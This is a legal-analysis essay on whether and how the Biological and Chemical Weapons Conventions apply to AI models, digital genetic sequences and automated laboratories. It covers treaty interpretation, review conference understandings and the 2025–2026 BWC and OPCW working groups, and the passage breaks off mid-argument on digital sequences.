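# How the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions apply to AI models and digital designs

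## What do the two treaties ban, and what is the question about AI?

Most of the world's states have renounced weapons that work by disease or poison by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 states parties, meaning states bound by the treaty. The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but left governments free to develop and stockpile them.

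The CWC has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the BWC has no comparable body. Talks on a verification protocol for the BWC collapsed in 2001, and the treaty has only a support unit of four posts (de Vries, Burck and Veini, *The Biological Weapons Convention at Fifty*, 2025). Disputes over the BWC's meaning are therefore left mostly to its member governments.

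The drafters of both treaties had physical things in mind, such as cultures, chemicals, shells and spray tanks. Much of the work that leads to such things now happens on computers. A researcher can store a genome as a text file, have an AI model propose a new protein, and order the matching DNA from a company. How far does the treaties' language on agents, munitions and equipment apply to these files and models? What do governments owe one another when private companies and scientists make them?

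### The banned objects and the banned acts

Under Article I of the BWC, each party undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items listed in its two paragraphs. Paragraph 1 covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins", whatever their origin, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. A toxin is a poison of the kind that living organisms produce. Paragraph 2 covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use those agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in war. The treaty has no article of definitions and leaves "agent", "toxin" and "equipment" undefined.

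Two later articles matter as much for AI as the ban itself. Article III forbids parties from transferring the weapons to anyone or helping other states acquire them. Article IV requires parties to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on their territory and anywhere else under their jurisdiction or control.

The CWC is longer and more exact. Its Article I, which the US Departments of State and Commerce's *CWC Treaty* page reproduces, bans much the same acts and adds three more: using chemical weapons, engaging in military preparations to use them, and helping "in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids to a party. Article II, in the text on the OPCW website, then defines a chemical weapon in three parts, any one of which is enough:

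- toxic chemicals and their precursors (the reactants from which someone makes them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited";
- munitions and devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" by releasing such chemicals, so that their toxicity does the damage;
- equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the employment of those munitions and devices.

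Toxins fall under both treaties, since they are chemicals as well as products of living things.

### The general purpose criterion

Both treaties ban an agent or chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Because of it, neither ban is limited to a fixed list of substances.

Armies have used chlorine as a choking agent, and factories use it to make plastics. The first step in applying the CWC is to decide whether chlorine is a toxic chemical, meaning one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently. It is, so the treaty covers it from the outset. The second step is to consider its purpose. Article II permits industrial purposes, such as making plastics, along with research, medical, protective and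 some other purposes. The third step is to check that the type and amount of the chemical suit the stated purpose, which OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the "principle of consistency". A plant with a few weeks' supply for its production line passes, but one with a hundred times what its line could use would have to explain the excess, even if it says the chlorine is for plastics.

Suppose a military programme takes one of the factory's cylinders to fill shells. The chlorine itself is unchanged, but it is now a chemical weapon, even while it is still in the cylinder, because the treaty counts a weapon's components as weapons when they are stored separately. The ban applies whether or not a chemical appears in the treaty's three schedules, which list the chemicals for inspectors to verify.

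The BWC reaches a similar result with a slightly different test. The CWC test depends first on what the holder intends, while the test in paragraph 1 of BWC Article I depends on whether the types and quantities have a peaceful justification. An outsider can judge that to some extent without knowing the holder's intent. People often call the BWC definition "intent-based", which is fair shorthand, although the definition doesn't contain the word "intent".

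For AI, the most important feature of the criterion is that it only separates lawful from unlawful members of a class, so a thing must belong to the class before its purpose matters. A bad purpose turns chlorine into a chemical weapon because chlorine is already a toxic chemical, but it can't turn a lorry or a spreadsheet into a toxic chemical. Someone who argues that the treaties cover AI "because they ban by purpose" therefore still has to show either that a model or a file belongs to one of the classes, or that the argument can rest on a banned act instead.

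### How lawyers read a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out the rules for interpreting treaties. That convention entered into force in 1980, after the BWC, and does not apply retroactively. This makes little difference, because the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, regards the same rules as customary law, which binds states anyway.

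Article 31 starts with the "ordinary meaning" of a treaty's terms, read in good faith, in context, and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. A term has a special meaning only if it is established that the parties intended one. Context means the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and it often provides the best arguments. In Article X of the BWC, for instance, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A lawyer arguing that Article I does not cover data can point out that the drafters used the word "information" in Article X but not in the ban. A lawyer arguing the opposite can cite the preamble, in which the parties say they are determined to "exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using biological agents and toxins as weapons.

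Both moves are legitimate, but they have different uses. Object and purpose help an interpreter choose between meanings that the words can bear, but they are a poor basis for adding a noun that the drafters left out. A rule that everything which might help a biological weapons programme is itself a biological weapon would serve the preamble's aim very well. It would also ban most microbiology textbooks, which is hard to reconcile with Article X.

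Article 31 also requires the interpreter to take account of what the parties have done since. A subsequent agreement is a later agreement between them on what the treaty means or how it applies; subsequent practice is conduct in applying the treaty that establishes such agreement. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, a resolution of 2018, sets out the Commission's conclusions on the subject and calls both of these "authentic means of interpretation". The Commission's draft of 2016, which CAVV's *Advies inzake de latere overeenstemming en latere praktijk* (2017), an opinion from the Dutch government's advisers on international law, reprints in full, is more detailed on how much they weigh:

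- The parties must share an understanding of the treaty, know that they share it and accept it, though it need not be legally binding.
- Weight depends on how clear and specific the agreement or practice is and, for practice, on whether and how states repeat it.
- Silence can count as acceptance, but only where the circumstances call for some reaction.
- A consensus decision at a conference of the parties can embody a subsequent agreement if it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means. That is how the statements of BWC review conferences acquire legal force.

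The draft also excludes the conduct of companies, scientists and campaign groups from subsequent practice, though that conduct may help in assessing what states do. This matters for AI because private firms have written most of the rules that govern their own models. If every AI developer treated its biology tools as though the BWC covered them, that would prove nothing about the BWC until governments took the same position. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that broad support for screening DNA orders, among industry and scientific bodies as well as governments, "may reflect state practice". This is somewhat too generous, because only the support from governments can reflect state practice.

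The negotiating record comes last, under Article 32. An interpreter may always consult it to confirm a meaning reached by other means, but may use it to settle the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The record is of limited use for AI because negotiators in 1971 did not discuss protein-design software, and their silence is not evidence that they meant to leave it out. The record can still show how they thought about the closest subjects, such as research and know-how.

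The BWC is equally authentic in English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese, and under Article 33 its terms are presumed to mean the same in each. If they differ, and the ordinary rules of interpretation do not remove the difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. An argument that rests on a nuance of the English word "equipment" therefore also has to be consistent with the other four texts.

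The Commission describes interpretation as "a single combined operation", in which the reader gives each means its appropriate emphasis. The order in which these rules appear does not rank them, and the reader does not eliminate possible meanings one rule at a time.

### Old words and new technology

The leading case on whether the meaning of a treaty's words can change over time is a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan river, which the International Court of Justice (2009) decided. A treaty of 1858 gave Costa Rica a right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio", which the Court read as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court applied the present meaning of "commerce", which includes carrying tourists, rather than its meaning in 1858. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), a post on an international law blog, summarises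 the reasoning that the term's meaning can change because the parties had used a generic term and created a perpetual regime. Lawyers call this evolutionary interpretation. It rests on what the parties presumably intended when they concluded the treaty, and later practice can help to show that they meant a term to be capable of evolving.

The BWC fits the pattern very well. "Biological agents" is a generic term, the treaty is of unlimited duration, and Article XII provides for reviews that take new scientific and technological developments into account. Alexanian and colleagues make this case persuasively for synthetic DNA and RNA. A virus that a laboratory assembles from synthetic DNA is a biological agent, whether or not anyone in 1972 could have foreseen it.

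But the San Juan judgment also shows the limits of evolutionary interpretation. The court held that "commerce" had come to include tourism, but it denied Costa Rica any right to navigate the river with police vessels, because policing was not commerce in 1858 or in 2009. A treaty term can cover new kinds of things, but only if they fall within its meaning. It is not obvious that a file describing a virus is a new kind of virus.

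A second argument is that international law is "technology-neutral", meaning that its rules apply to past and present technologies unless a treaty excludes some of them. Alexanian and colleagues base this partly on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court held that the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, whatever their technology. De Vries and colleagues argue similarly that the BWC's "technologically neutral language" guarantees that it covers "all biological agents and technologies".

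Neutrality means that novelty is no defence, so a state cannot say that its toxin is exempt because an AI model designed it. It does not show that the treaty covers *technologies* as such. On this point de Vries and colleagues go slightly further than the text, since Article I bans agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. The 1996 opinion is also of limited help, because the Court was applying rules that already governed weapons in general. Nobody doubted that a nuclear bomb was a weapon, but it is unclear whether an AI model is one.

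### The things to classify

The items in dispute differ a good deal in how close they stand to anything physical.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, are farthest away. They can perform a wide variety of tasks and learn mostly from text and images, with biology as one subject among thousands. A biological design tool is narrower. Developers train it on biological data, and it predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Both kinds of model consist of weights, the long list of numbers set during training that determines how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

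The models produce or work on computational designs, which exist only as data. One kind is a digital sequence, which is the order of the bases in DNA or RNA, or of the amino acids in a protein. Another is a molecular design, which records how the atoms in a chemical are bonded. The term also covers production plans. A design cannot itself make anyone ill. It becomes physical when someone makes the molecule, and companies now do this for DNA commercially, with a customer sending a sequence and receiving the matching nucleic acid.

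In an automated laboratory, software directs robots that mix, heat, culture and measure. Such a laboratory is clearly equipment in the everyday sense, but whether it counts as equipment under the treaties depends on what someone designed it to do.

These systems are now capable enough for the legal question to matter in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models would help, but the companies acted on it despite commercial reasons to release the models without restrictions. Alexanian and colleagues report that DNA synthesis has become much cheaper and more accessible in recent years, and that this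 makes it easier to acquire prohibited pathogens and toxins.

### Four questions

The question of whether the treaties apply to an item combines four questions, and people who disagree are often answering different ones. Is the item a banned object? Is someone performing a banned act, such as developing, transferring or assisting? Is the purpose permitted? Does the state have a duty to prevent the conduct, whoever is responsible?

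Suppose a file contains the design of a new toxin that nobody has made yet. Calling the file itself a toxin is a stretch. But if the file belongs to a military programme that means to make and use the toxin, the programme may already be *developing* a weapon, even if the file is not itself a toxin. If the file belongs to a team working on an antidote, the protective purpose may make the whole activity lawful. If it belongs to a private company, the treaties do not bind the company directly, because their obligations fall on states. The state where the company works must still take the measures needed to prevent it from developing a biological weapon.

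Finding that a model is not one of the listed objects therefore doesn't fully settle whether the treaties cover it, but the finding still matters because several other provisions refer back to the list. Article III of the BWC forbids transferring the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery specified in Article I. If a model is none of these, handing it over is not a banned transfer, and anyone challenging the handover has to show that it was assistance.

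### Three views

Opinion on the matter falls into three broad camps.

One view is that the treaties already cover AI because they ban activities by their purpose. In *The INTENT Framework* (2025), Bijl, Cürük and Ding call the BWC definition "future-proof" and see no need to rewrite it. They think the real weakness is that intent is hard to prove and the treaty has no means of verification. They conclude that the BWC can deal with AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that lower the barriers to weapons development, because such threats "still use biological agents". That is plainly true of the pathogens, but only indirectly true of language models, which use no biological agents themselves but may advise a person who does. The better argument for this view is that the verbs "develop" and "assist" are not evidently limited to physical things. The drafters would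 have recognised at once that a government building a model to design weapons was doing what they meant to ban.

A second camp reads the treaties as banning physical things and reaching data only indirectly: as a step in developing a weapon, as help to somebody else's programme, as evidence of purpose, or as something a state must control to prevent banned activities. The text gives this view solid support. Paragraph 1 of BWC Article I refers to "quantities", a word that fits physical substances better than files that anyone can copy without limit. The CWC defines a toxic chemical as a chemical and a precursor as a "chemical reactant", and for the purposes of its article on permitted activities it defines "production" as formation through chemical reaction. The chapter by Alexanian and colleagues is one of the fullest arguments for a broad reading, but it does not contradict any of this,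 because the synthetic nucleic acids it discusses are molecules. The practical difficulty with this view is that a state could assemble a complete library of weapon designs, keep everything needed to make them on short notice, and maintain that it possessed nothing the treaty bans. Its critics would then have to show that this work violated the ban on developing weapons.

The third camp sees a gap that needs new wording. In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) propose adding "digital systems, computer code" to the definition of biological and toxin weapons, where these are designed to enable the production or use of agents for hostile purposes. Their main example is an attacker who breaks into a DNA synthesis company and alters an order so that the machine makes the DNA for a toxin instead of a harmless protein. But they describe the hack as a novel "method of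 production", and Article I covers toxins whatever their method of production, so the ban already covers a toxin made this way. The text is less clear about the malicious code before the machine has made anything. The ban does not cover another of their cases, a cyberattack that only stops the production of medicines, as when the NotPetya malware halted vaccine manufacture at the drug company Merck in 2017. Such an attack involves no agent or toxin, so it is fair to ask whether it belongs in a treaty on biological weapons.

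All three camps can agree that a pathogen designed by an AI model and made by a state for hostile use is a biological weapon. They disagree about how the treaty applies before anything physical exists, who has to act, and what governments should do. Borkar and colleagues want the parties to affirm their wider definition as a clarification, at a review conference or a special meeting. The Commission's draft conclusions presume that parties who agree on a reading of their treaty intend to interpret it, not amend it. That presumption would support such a statement if its wording stayed within the meanings that the text of Article I allows. Adding computer code to a list of weapons, equipment and means of delivery looks more like an amendment. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties has accepted it, and only for the states that have accepted it.

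## What have governments agreed about new science, and does it cover AI?

The BWC's parties have agreed on several statements about how Article I applies to new science. None of them mentions AI, but the claim that the treaty already covers AI is based largely on their general wording.

The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years. If they reach consensus, they adopt a final declaration that covers the treaty article by article. Diplomats use the term "additional understanding" for a statement in the declaration about what an article means or how to implement it.

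### From genetic engineering to "other fields of science"

The first review conference, in 1980, found Article I comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments. The second, in 1986, was more specific because genetic engineering had become an industry and governments feared its military use. The parties declared that Article I applies to all relevant developments in fields such as microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology. They also declared that the treaty covers artificially created agents and toxins, whatever the method of production, and synthetic analogues of natural toxins.

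By the Fourth Review Conference (1996), the parties had extended this to agents that someone has altered and added the words "as well as their components". They did not define "components", the word that matters most for genetic sequences. They also added genome studies to the list of fields.

The Fifth Review Conference (2001–2002) produced no declaration. The Sixth (2006) replaced the list of fields with a general statement, in which the parties reaffirmed that Article I applies to every relevant advance, whether it comes from the life sciences or arises "in other fields of science". The Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints this text. The 2011 and 2016 conferences kept the statement, which remains the latest agreed wording on the subject.

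The Ninth Review Conference (2022) did not renew it. According to the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference*, a committee reviewed the treaty article by article in 11 meetings but could not reach consensus. On the last day, the conference also failed to agree on a final declaration. The policy brief by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) links the failure to recent allegations that some states were doing research related to biological weapons. Russia had made such allegations that year about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine.

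The 2022 conference created a Working Group, open to all parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, and decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments. None of its decisions interprets Article I.

### What it means for Article I to "apply to" a development

The 2006 formula covers AI, because computer science is a field of science and software that proposes new proteins is "relevant" to the BWC in any ordinary sense of the word. It is harder to say what follows when Article I "applies to" a scientific development.

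On a broad reading, Article I bans a scientific development itself when it is made for hostile purposes, so an AI model built for those purposes is a prohibited item, like a culture of anthrax. On a narrow reading, Article I governs only what people do with the development. A state may not use AI to develop or produce the agents and weapons that the article lists, but AI models are not added to that list.

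The formula applies to DNA sequencing, which is plainly a development in the life sciences, yet nobody thinks that a sequencing machine is a biological weapon. Paragraph 2 of Article I covers equipment only if it was designed to use agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A defender of the broad reading can answer that sequencing machines are lawful because their owners use them peacefully, but if an owner's bad purpose were enough to bring any relevant technology under the ban, the design condition would be redundant.

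The rest of the 2006 declaration also favours the narrow reading. In its opening paragraph on Article I, the parties describe the article as covering agents, toxins and their components. They mention less tangible things under Article III, on transfers, where they refer to "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials", but they do not use those words under Article I.

Even on the narrow reading, the formula means that a government that used an AI model to design a toxin weapon could not argue that the parties of 1972 had only laboratory methods in mind. It also supports reading "develop" to include work on a computer.

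The parties have used an additional understanding to fill a gap in Article I before. The article doesn't mention using biological weapons, and in 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add use. The conference instead declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I", and the parties repeated this in 2006. The reasoning is sound, because a state must acquire or retain a weapon before it can use it. A statement that a government develops a weapon when it trains a model in order to design one would be similar, because it would explain the verb "develop", which is already in the text. A statement that computer code is a biological weapon would be much harder to defend as interpretation.

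### Are the understandings law or politics?

An interpreter may have to take the additional understandings into account even if they create no obligations of their own, because a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention need not be legally binding. Diplomats often describe final declarations as politically binding, but that doesn't rule out a legal effect.

Not every consensus decision is such an agreement. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, the effect of a conference decision depends mainly on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. Some decisions express agreement in substance on what the treaty means, but the Commission observed that decisions often just offer a range of practical options for carrying it out.

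A single declaration can contain both interpretations and recommendations, so each sentence has to be classified separately. In 2006 the parties declared that artificially created agents "are unequivocally covered by Article I", which is explicitly an interpretation. Under Article IV, the duty to prevent, they recognised the importance of codes of conduct for scientists and called on governments to encourage them. This is a recommendation, and a state that ignores it has not misread the treaty. The call for "effective national export controls" under Article III falls in between, since it concerns how governments should meet a duty they already have.

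There is a strong case for treating the core understandings on Article I as subsequent agreements, because the parties adopted them by consensus and have repeated their substance for thirty years. One weakness is that many parties stay away from review conferences. Even in 2022, only 137 delegations took part. But a public declaration on the scope of a weapons ban, repeated at successive conferences, seems to call for a reaction from any party that disagrees, so the silence of absent parties can count as acceptance.

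Delegates treat wording from earlier conferences as more than rhetoric. Guthrie, in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports for a network of non-governmental organisations, describes a small dispute over the 2011 declaration's request for information "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegations compared the six official language versions, found that the other five all meant every two years, and saw that the parties' practice matched. A lawyer would interpret a treaty in much the same way. In the same week, delegations agreed on a paragraph about restricting transfers only after its drafters rewrote it to recall understandings from earlier conferences.

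The earlier understandings still stand, even though the parties failed to restate them at the Ninth BWC Review Conference in 2022. A subsequent agreement doesn't lapse because the parties fail to repeat it, and nobody at the conference formally withdrew these. The conference also told the new Working Group to take into account "all documents agreed by the States Parties under the Convention", though without prejudice to any state's position. The latest agreed wording on science and Article I still dates from 2016, before AI systems could design working proteins to order.

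More specific understandings also carry more weight. The understandings are close to conclusive for a virus assembled from synthetic DNA, because the parties directly addressed artificial agents and methods of production. For an AI model, they establish only that using AI does not excuse a violation. The phrase "other fields of science" is too general to show that the parties shared a view on whether a file or a set of model weights can be a banned object, and there is no sign that they discussed the question.

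### What individual states have said since 2023

No government appears to have given the other BWC parties an interpretation of Article I that addresses AI models or digital designs. Governments have talked about AI as a danger and as a tool for checking compliance, but those statements do not settle what the treaty covers.

The most widely shared statement about risk, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, was made outside the BWC. In it, 28 countries and the European Union expressed particular concern about the risks of advanced AI in biotechnology. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as India, Brazil and other developing countries, but not Russia or Iran. The declaration is very weak evidence of what the BWC means, because its signatories were not applying the treaty and made up a small minority of its parties.

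In his opening remarks to the BWC Working Group in August 2026, its Brazilian chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, used recent advances in AI to argue for finishing the negotiations. Guthrie reports that Meyer pointed to the recent use of AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse. Meyer did not say whether Article I covers the design files, and a chair's opening remarks would not bind the parties even if he had.

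The United States has concentrated on verification. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the US would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss what such a system could do, such as detecting unusual bioengineering in genomic data. If it worked, it would help establish whether a state had broken the rules, but not whether those rules cover data. The US was less enthusiastic about one form of verification in August 2026, when its delegation questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements in the Working Group's text.

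The United Kingdom has treated the matter as one of scientific review. The catalogue of British documents kept by CBW Events, Guthrie's research service, includes working papers from August 2023 and August 2024 that give examples of scientific advances relevant to the treaty. The title of the later paper calls them "worthy of review". That description implies that the advances are relevant to the BWC, but it doesn't mean the treaty bans any form of them.

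China's main contribution on the conduct of science is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct that Chinese, American and other researchers wrote together. In August 2026 the US wanted to delete the Working Group's reference to them, Iran wanted to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". This dispute over voluntary principles suggests that governments would also struggle to agree on a binding definition that included software.

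Russia and Iran have focused on other issues. In August 2025, Russia submitted a paper on the principles of the planned science mechanism. A year later, it insisted on the role of consensus in that mechanism and pressed for measures on military laboratories abroad. Iran's paper for the August 2026 session called for a ban on attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. The non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries that includes Iran, have long wanted a legally binding protocol and fuller access to technology under Article X. Many of them therefore have reason to be wary of a broad reading of Article I, which exporters could use to justify refusing them AI tools.

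CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* is an incomplete catalogue of documents. None of its 50 most recent entries, which run from December 2024 to August 2026, mentions AI in its title. Titles are weak evidence, because a paper on scientific developments may well discuss AI. But a government that wanted other governments to adopt a position on AI and Article I would probably have mentioned AI in the title.

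None of this shows that governments agree on what the treaty means, so it gives little help in interpreting the treaty. A government can warn that AI makes biological weapons easier to build whether it thinks the treaty bans only the weapons or also covers the models.

### Where the Working Group stands

The Working Group has met since 2023 and works by consensus. Its mandate covers scientific developments, verification, national implementation and four other topics. It is supposed to send recommendations to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

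The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, has a seven-paragraph section on science. The section refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not mention AI. Most of its paragraphs encourage voluntary steps, such as sharing national experience and scanning for early signs of misuse.

One paragraph comes closer to a legal duty. It concerns national measures to "prohibit and prevent" the deliberate misuse of biology that new technologies may make possible. The verbs come from Article IV, and the wording could easily cover a person who uses an AI model to design a pathogen. But the measures are meant to prevent the misuse of biology. The paragraph describes technology as a source of the danger and does not suggest that a technology could itself be a banned item.

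Some experts wanted the draft to go further. *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), collects proposals by three specialists. Cassidy Nelson asked the parties to make AI and the life sciences the first theme of the new science mechanism, and to name "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology" in the paragraph on codes of conduct. Geoffrey Otim proposed a common safety framework for AI tools that design biological structures, with safety filters and levels of access that depend on risk. Sana Zakaria wanted the mechanism's findings on such tools to reach governments in time to help them close gaps in their national laws. These proposals would become evidence of what the BWC means only if governments adopted them.

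Nelson also proposed that governments treat cloud computing and access credits for online services as material assistance under the draft's provisions on exchanging "equipment" for peaceful purposes. The proposal is meant to give poorer countries access to computing power, but it could also affect how the Article I ban is read, because the ban uses the word "equipment" too. A government that accepted computing services as equipment for peaceful exchange would have a weaker argument that equipment in Article I must be a physical object. It would still have a reason to deny that the ban covers those services, because Article I is limited to equipment designed for hostile use.

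Progress on the report was slow at first and then rather quick. In December 2025, delegates had formally agreed on about half the text (Guthrie 2025). By the end of the August 2026 session they had agreed on 93.5 per cent, counting text accepted only in informal talks. Guthrie notes in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that this left five working days before the group's mandate expired. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

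The percentage overstates how secure the outcome is. Delegates accepted each paragraph assuming they would accept the whole report, and if the report fails, they are free to abandon all of them. The unresolved points included whether the new bodies must decide by consensus, what the annual meeting of parties may do, and who may pay into the fund for international cooperation. None of these points is about AI, but disagreement over any of them could block the science mechanism meant to examine AI.

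The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, before the parties had agreed on the report. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive capability more accessible, and urged the parties to reach consensus that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He also pointed out that the BWC has no permanent body to assess scientific developments (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

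Even an agreed report would not settle the scope of Article I. It would go to the 2027 conference as a set of recommendations. If the conference created the science mechanism, its experts could explain what AI models can do and report to the parties every year. The parties would still have to agree on what the treaty means for those models.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The CWC already has a system for scientific advice like the one the BWC's parties are trying to set up. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, has followed computing and AI for more than a decade. In July 2024 the OPCW's Director-General announced a temporary working group of the board to study AI. The OPCW published the group's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026.

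The group had 15 members from 14 states parties, drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired it. During its one-year mandate in 2025, it held full meetings in The Hague and Shanghai and heard 26 presentations. Its objective was to understand AI's effect on the "object and purpose" of the CWC and to identify risks and opportunities for carrying out the treaty. It had to examine six technical areas, including predicting how to synthesise chemicals, automated production, the reliability of data, and training by simulation.

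The group found that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the CWC. The tools that speed up legitimate research could also reduce the time and expertise that someone needs to design or modify a toxic chemical. It found too that automated laboratories could alter the traditional signs of weapons work. It made 16 recommendations:

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
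| Continued monitoring | 2 | Regular assessments of AI and of automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 4 | Contact with companies that sell synthesis-planning software; a list of signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | AI help in processing states' declarations and finding anomalies in them |
| The OPCW's own readiness | 5 | Hiring AI specialists; a secure chatbot; mapping the chemicals related to known agents |
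| Capacity building | 2 | Training for states parties; pairing states with more and less AI experience |

None of these recommendations concerns legal scope, including whether a molecular design or software can be a chemical weapon, and the group's executive summary contains no finding on that question. The group wrote that people could use AI tools "in ways that undermine the Convention", a phrase broad enough to include accidents and ignorance as well as breaches.

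In the recommendation on signs of misuse, possible indicators include making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason and "unusual query patterns on synthesis platforms". Under Article II, toxic chemicals made without a permitted purpose are chemical weapons, while a strange pattern of queries is only information that might lead an investigator to a weapon. The group listed them together because it wanted to help authorities notice misuse, and the legal difference hardly matters for that purpose.

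The group's silence leaves open whether the CWC covers software. Its task was technical, and an advisory panel cannot adopt an interpretation on behalf of the parties. For software companies, though, it recommended that the OPCW raise awareness and encourage good governance, as one would expect if the group regarded the software as a risk to manage.

### How the CWC's parties settled a different dispute

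Governments can deal with a disputed phrase in a treaty without amending it. The CWC's parties did so on 1 December 2021, when their annual conference adopted a decision on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics, sedatives and opioids.

The dispute was about police use. Article II of the CWC permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Riot control agents, such as tear gas, have irritating or disabling effects that pass soon after exposure ends. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control, so some governments thought police could use stronger chemicals too. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by releasing an aerosol of opioids related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Critics of such weapons argued that nobody can control the dose each person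 in a crowd or room inhales, and that a broad reading of the exception would let states develop new chemical weapons in the name of policing.

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led a campaign of several years for a common position. The 2021 decision records the understanding that the aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It applies the general purpose criterion. The chemicals already counted as toxic chemicals, so the only question was whether a particular use was exempt. A hospital can still use the same substance as an anaesthetic. The conference ruled out the exemption for aerosolised use in law enforcement and did not address other disputes about law enforcement.

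The vote was 85 in favour and 10 against, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. The CWC allows its conference to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting when consensus fails, so the decision passed easily. Its weight as an interpretation of the treaty is less certain. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as a subsequent agreement because some parties to the whaling treaty, notably Japan, had not supported them. Russia could make the same argument about the 2021 decision. The decision doesn't have the authority of an agreement among all the parties, but an interpreter may still consider it as supplementary evidence and as the practice of the organisation that implements the CWC.

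Consensus gives an understanding more legal weight, so on this point the BWC's understandings on artificial agents are stronger than the CWC decision, although the BWC has much weaker institutions. But requiring consensus lets a single government stop the others from trying to reach an understanding.

The most useful feature of the 2021 decision for AI is its narrow scope. The conference addressed only one class of chemicals, one way of using them and one phrase in the treaty. A comparable decision might record that designing a toxic chemical on a computer for use in a weapon is part of "developing" that weapon. It would leave aside whether the design file is a weapon and would not need to define AI. Under the CWC, such a decision could pass even with ten votes against.

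According to the UN's machine transcript of the BWC Working Group's final meeting in August 2026, delegates spent part of the last afternoon debating whether to say that an advisory group "should" provide a factual report on international cooperation. The US wanted "may", Iran wanted something stronger, and France suggested keeping all the options open.

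## Is a digital genetic sequence a biological agent?

The BWC's parties have never said whether a digital sequence can be a biological agent, so the answer has to come from the text of Article I and from how governments have treated DNA, the closest physical equivalent. The better reading is that a sequence held as data is not an agent, a toxin or a component of either. The opposing argument still deserves serious consideration, because companies now routinely make DNA from such files for customers.

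### The case for counting the file

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". The word "other" extends this beyond microbes, and nothing in the article requires an agent to be alive. A virus particle is little more than a set of genetic instructions in a protein shell. It is inert outside a cell, but smallpox virus in a freezer is still a biological agent. If inert instructions count as an agent when they are stored in DNA, the same instructions arguably count when they are stored on a disk.

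The 2006 understanding on Article I, which was before the Seventh BWC Review Conference in 2011, mentions "components", which gives this argument some support. A virus's genome is the component that largely determines what the virus does, and the order of its bases distinguishes it from other genomes.

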